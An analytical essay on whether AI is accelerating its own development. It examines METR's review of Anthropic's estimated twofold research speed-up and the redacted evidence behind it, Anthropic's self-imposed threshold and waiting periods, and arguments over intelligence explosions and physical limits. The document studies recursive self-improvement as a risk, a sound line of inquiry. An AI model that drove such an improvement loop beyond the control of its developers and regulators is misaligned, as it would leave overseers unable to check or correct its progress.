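The system card for the model Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models provide the newest data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

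METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be now without AI, compared with twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic's policy mentions both comparisons.

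Most of this help still comes from AI systems that assist researchers rather than work alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that the newer figure is close to her calculation of 10, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

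METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within 12 months, including shortages of compute, data and new methods. It found no significant ones, but it is not confident in this conclusion because its assessment changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV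 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. This reason is plausible if METR is right about the cause of the speed-up, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from testing the most important claim.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

METR's figure of about 2 is for October and includes newer models, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's August report, which covered models up to 15 July. METR assessed the August report separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

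Anthropic and METR differ more over presentation than over the number. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private version of the August report. Anthropic wrote in that version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 seemed "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Someone who read only "less than a factor of 2" in the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. METR said publicly that this version understated the acceleration, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

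Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. A few days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In its filing of 2 November, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes that model as not having met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

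These statements are compatible, because a company can expect a doubling before any released model shows it. One good reason to let expectations count is that the research behind a model is finished before anyone can measure the result, so a company that waited for proof might act too late. In the same series of filings, Anthropic also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. A threshold that a company can meet by private forecast gives earlier warning, but outsiders cannot verify that it has been met.

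### Objections to the twofold estimate

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises Toby Ord's alternative explanation of the test scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for this jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is half a year of progress at the old pace, which a single jump could explain. After another year, Ord's explanation would predict a total of 3.3 years' worth of old progress since October 2025, and METR's would predict 3.8. The measurements are so uncertain that it might still be impossible to determine which explanation is right.

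METR's finding about training compute counts somewhat against Ord's explanation, though compute that grows steadily on average can still increase in one large step. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. This is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't help readers judge how good the redacted evidence is. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

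The comparison with other developers is harder to dismiss. When METR included their models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If the earlier pace was slow, part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much would be a better baseline.

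The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that such tests measure the right thing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that they consist of tasks with answers a computer can check, which are the tasks developers train their models to do. He contrasts them with an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at most of the rest, including choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had not worked. METR acknowledges that its index covers only easily checked tasks and may therefore exaggerate progress. The experiment is consistent with METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It is evidence against AI soon taking over the whole research process, but not against a twofold speed-up with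 people in charge.

Salvaggio also notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress could have made them more attractive. Noahpinion objects that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index and on data that nobody else can see. Both points are reasons to give the estimate less weight than a public result that others had repeated, though neither shows that it is wrong. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements, which is another reason for caution, although most of those on the project settled on a figure of about 2.

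Ramez Naam's September estimate of a much weaker loop predates METR's data. If METR is right, Naam's estimate of AI's contribution was too low. A factor of 1.4 would still not show how much of the gain came from AI, and none of these figures shows whether the next gain will be larger.

### A speed limit on the loop

A rule could also act on the loop itself, by setting a minimum time between generations. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress for such a rule, which he compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety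 research.

In Ord's terms, a waiting period is a legal floor under the generation time. Suppose that training a model takes 30 days, that each model can start work on its successor only after the wait, and that each generation doubles efficiency. With a 14-day wait, about eight generations fit into a year and efficiency rises some 300-fold. With a 90-day wait, only three generations fit and efficiency rises eightfold. Any such floor rules out singular growth, but growth could still be very fast if the wait is short.

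The rule would not stop progress during the wait, because older models could continue research and people could improve the tools around them. It would bind only companies under its jurisdiction. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei gives officials great power over AI without explaining who would control the officials, and that rules for the largest laboratories could help them keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal avoids one difficulty with Anthropic's threshold, since an inspector can count 90 days without deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

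## Whether the exploding quantity can be measured, and where it would stop

Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research requires a scale of progress, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. If "twice as intelligent" has no definite meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could say at what level growth takes off or whether it is speeding up.

Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it as efficiency in learning new skills, so a system that needs enormous amounts of training to do well counts as less intelligent than its test scores suggest. The second is that even people who agreed on how to rank every AI system would still have to assign numbers to the ranks, and the choice of numbers determines the shape of the growth curve.

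### One chess program on three scales

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict the results of games between them. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose that a program gains 100 points every year and plays against its original version:

| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
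| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program improves linearly in Elo points and exponentially in odds, while its chance of winning levels off. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields because its progress is only linear, although the same results could equally well be called exponential.

The growth exponent p also changes with the scale. If A stands for the odds, A grows exponentially and p is 1. The Elo rating rises with the logarithm of A, so it grows at a constant rate and its p is 0. The threshold on a rate, p = 1, therefore has no definite meaning for intelligence until someone chooses a scale. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural scale, on which doubling means getting the same result from half the compute. Estimates of the returns to research, r, mostly avoid the objection, but only because they are about efficiency rather than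 intelligence.

Ord has a partial answer that applies to intelligence too. The curve A = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Its natural logarithm is much smaller, 13.8 when A is a million, but also becomes infinite at t = 1. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Switching between similar measures does not change the date of a singularity, so people can agree on whether growth is singular without agreeing on which of these measures to use.

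They may still differ on whether growth is faster than exponential. For example, when A grows at a rate of A × log A, A grows faster than exponentially but log A grows only exponentially. This limits the usefulness of Ord's answer, because hardly anyone expects a literal singularity. An intelligence explosion that stays finite is "rapid" only on a particular scale or in its effects on the world.

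### Infinities that belong to the scale

Unlike the other two measures in the table, the chance of winning can never exceed 100 per cent. A measure with a limit like this can reach its maximum while another becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a system works before it fails.

Suppose that an AI system does one-hour tasks and gets half of them right, and that its success rate then rises by 5 percentage points a month:

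| Month | Success rate | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 5 | 75% | 4 hours |
| 9 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.5% | 200 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

After t months, the mean time between failures is 20/(10 − t) hours. The growth equation gives the same kind of curve for p = 2, with a singularity in month 10. Here the singularity means only that the system's failure rate on one kind of task has fallen steadily to zero.

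Physicists call an infinity of this sort a coordinate singularity. The equations for a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 contain one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each hour of work, it completes half of all tasks that are 13.5 hours long. The horizon rises to 69 hours if the chance falls to 1 per cent and to 693 hours if it falls to 0.1 per cent, and it is infinite if the agent never fails.

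An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on computer tasks of any length, of the kinds that METR tests. Ord points out that such a system might still be uncreative, unable to keep learning, or unable to learn from a few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. METR's current tasks cannot measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Singular growth also requires rapidly falling generation times, and Ord doubts that growth in a measure of duration would come with them.

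He has a similar worry about effective compute. Even with unlimited compute, current methods might not succeed at work that no program can score. Efficiency could then become infinite in a mathematical model even if AI did not surpass people at everything.

### What a period of growth can reveal

Even with a perfect scale, no one could confirm a singularity in advance, because measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth is singular, as Ord points out.

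Two hypothetical processes both start at A = 1 and improve at a rate of A² until A reaches 1,000. The first then continues at that rate, while the second switches to a rate of 1,000 × A. The first becomes infinite at t = 1 and the second never does, although they are identical until t = 0.999. A process that has been growing exponentially can also start to grow faster than exponentially later.

A ceiling can be just as hard to detect. Ord mentions the standard equation for growth that levels off at a height K:

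dA/dt = k × A − k × A²/K

If K is a trillion and A has reached a billion, the second term reduces the growth rate by only a tenth of 1 per cent. Nobody measures AI progress nearly that precisely, so a ceiling a thousand times higher than the present level would be practically invisible. (Growth does not have to slow down in this particular way, and a different equation might give more warning.)

Ord still regards returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He suggests also looking at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall. The same caution applies to Anthropic's policy, which involves judging whether continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. Measurements of the past year can inform that judgement, but they aren't enough to decide it.

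### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet rejects the whole picture of a mind improving itself. He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. He thinks most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He expects civilization as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but argues that no single mind could do so and that no single AI system could build one greater than itself.

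Yudkowsky quotes and answers much of this essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that every learner needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must need a lot. Human Go players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings.

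Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But the theorem gives equal weight to problems with no pattern at all. Someone who thinks every sequence of coin tosses equally likely will still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after seeing a thousand heads in a row. A rule devised in the eighteenth century and named after Pierre-Simon Laplace assumes only that the coin may have any bias, and puts the chance at

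(1,000 + 1)/(1,000 + 2) = 99.9 per cent

The rule would be useless in a world without patterns, but our world has them. Chollet's use of the theorem also annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial.

Chollet's argument is more persuasive for work that people have to do at the speed of the outside world. Go has exact rules and can be played entirely on a computer, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about running a hospital. Reed's argument about missing practice data is a more specific version of the same point. AI research is somewhere between Go and running a hospital, since a data centre supplies most of its environment but training runs still take time.

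Chollet also claims that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice because bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold them back. His main example is science. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, and he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Both arguments depend on the scale used to measure progress. Economic growth can be measured in money, but nobody has a unit for discoveries in physics, so Chollet's judgment that physics progressed linearly is only an impression.

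Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but can't run new physical experiments, and he guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. The formula for combining thinking and experiments gives a fairly close figure, 32 times, with equal weights and a ρ of 0, but only about twice the speed with a ρ of −1. His guess therefore depends on thinking being able to make up for scarce experiments.

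### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He gives five reasons:

- **Burden of proof.** Such growth would be extraordinary, so it requires extraordinarily good evidence.
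- **Harder ideas.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first.
- **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can become faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast.
- **Physical constraints.** Transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Weak effects of computing power.** Exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

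His main example from computing for the second reason is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much effort. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1 for the returns to research.

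In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues also put the historical return at about five, measured in computing power per dollar. They expect a lower figure if only the thinking is counted, because AI researchers would not automatically get more laboratories and machines. Even so, Moore's law is an example of research results accumulating faster than ideas get harder to find.

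The argument from weak effects has the same problem as the claim that chess progress is linear. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning at chess have, and so has METR's time horizon, at least over the range METR can measure. But neither shows that intelligence itself has grown exponentially. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, and Thorstad can still fairly ask what it would mean for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent.

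His point about bottlenecks is sound, but a tenfold limit would stop growth from accelerating forever, not from being very fast.

Thorstad's case is strongest on the burden of proof. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that any increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. Ord's result extends this objection to any observation over a limited range.

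The result also applies to the evidence for Thorstad's view. Slower progress in drugs, crops and chips does not prove that AI research will slow down in the same way. His argument is therefore most effective against a confident forecast that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude. A forecast of two or three very fast years needs less support because it is a smaller claim.

### Why the human level might not be special

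In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, objects to the threshold that people who expect a singularity usually choose, which is near human intelligence. He asks why runaway improvement in machines should begin at that particular level.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out Walsh's arguments alongside possible replies. One reply, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that an AI system could redesign both its hardware and its software. Bacteria can change their bodies and behaviour only by evolving. People can also change their behaviour by learning, but they still cannot redesign their brains. This difference is important, but it doesn't explain why the tipping point would be at the human level, because a much less capable machine could also rewrite its own code, though badly.

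A better reason is that people currently do the research, so progress changes when AI can replace them. The human level therefore matters as a comparison with the existing workforce, and the threshold need not be the ability of one typical researcher. A million copies of a somewhat weaker system might be enough, or the system might need the combined skills of a large team. Machines also reach the human level at different times for different tasks, so AI could take over research gradually, as in Davidson's model of training compute.

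Walsh also imagines a dog that thinks faster and faster but still never beats a decent chess player. He argues that faster computers, likewise, will not necessarily become more intelligent. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with Nick Bostrom's remark that an AI might think a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. The two claims are compatible, because speed is extremely useful to a mind that can already do a task but of little use to one that cannot do it at all.

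The dog example supports some kind of threshold. If no amount of speed lets a dog play chess well, there must be a minimum ability below which extra computing achieves nothing. Walsh's argument about the human level is a reason to doubt that this minimum is human intelligence, but not a reason to doubt that it exists.

### What physics allows

Even if nothing else stopped growth, physics would limit how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can do. Three limits come up most often in this debate.

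Rolf Landauer's limit applies to energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

k_B × T × ln 2

joules, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An Nvidia B200 uses about 1,000 watts to perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 5 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 170 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, chips could become roughly a million times as efficient before reaching the limit. A computer that never erased its intermediate results could in principle do better, because the limit applies only to erasure.

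In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann derived a limit for matter from quantum theory and Einstein's relation between mass and energy. A computer of mass m can process at most

m × c²/h

bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10^50.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a related limit in 2000. A physical system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, so it can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy,

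E = m × c² = 9 × 10^16 joules

4E/h = (4 × 9 × 10^16)/(6.63 × 10^−34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second

This is an upper limit and not a design, since Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees.

It would be about 2.7 × 10^30 times as fast as the Colossus data centre in 2025, counting an operation on a bit as one FLOP. That is 101 doublings, which would take about 200 years at one doubling every two years. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, they would take just under four years, or 13.5 years if no doubling could take less than a tenth of a year.

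Using more matter raises the total, but nothing can expand faster than light. The volume an expanding civilization can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, and each doubling of that volume takes about 1.26 times as long as the one before. Ord gives this as one reason why a higher level of intelligence that needed the resources of a whole galaxy would take a very long time to reach.

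### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Computing power and intelligence can have different limits. A tic-tac-toe program that never makes a mistake cannot improve, even on a faster computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is impractical to compute, so chess programs can keep improving.

Hutter thinks that intelligence in general may have a maximum too. He and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed scoring it from 0 to 1 by averaging an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer can run, so real agents can only get closer to it.

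A maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion only if the score is taken at face value, and it can mislead in the same way as a chess program's chance of winning. Hutter considers a program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, its intelligence becomes infinite when I reaches 1. He finds the first scale more natural for chess, where a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. In a contest between advanced systems, however, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race.

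Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence because he sees no good reason why they should be, but he cannot rule it out. If they were close, machines could think much faster than people without becoming incomprehensibly more intelligent.

Growth might also stop well below any maximum. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and adds that an explosion could stall because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Different explosions could then end at different levels, and none would have to produce a system resembling a perfect reasoner.

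### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far each feedback loop could raise effective compute before running into physical limits. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

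The paper's software figure has two parts. The first assumes that the first AI system equal to top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, whereas a person learns with about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would give a gain of five orders of magnitude. The second is a guess, with very wide uncertainty, that software could improve by another seven beyond that. For chips, the paper's estimate is about two orders of magnitude from current technology and about six as designs approach Landauer's limit, which agrees with the rough calculation for the B200.

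In 2012, Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources was implausible, even with better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues disagree, and estimate that software has room for a trillionfold gain. The least certain part of that estimate is the seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain, without which the possible gain would be 100,000-fold.

A gain in effective compute also does not translate directly into intelligence. They estimate that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold increase. Twelve orders of magnitude would therefore equal four such steps, if the relationship holds that far. In one of their scenarios, a software explosion slows down after only three orders of magnitude, or one step. That might not take machines far enough beyond people to count as an intelligence explosion.

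The full trillionfold gain takes about 40 doublings. In the earlier example, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, all 40 would take about 3.9 years and end less than a week before the date of the singularity. If r is 0.8, they would take about 860 years. By the end of the faster case, efficiency would be doubling in less than a day. Davidson and colleagues think a doubling every day or so is conceivable, partly because a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double that quickly. But training runs currently take months, so the minimum time needed to train each generation would probably slow the process long before efficiency reached its limit.

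Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it is limited. MIRI's reply to Chollet gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. Finite limits rule out a literal singularity in computing power, but they leave plenty of space for an explosion if the room for improvement is anywhere near 12 orders of magnitude.
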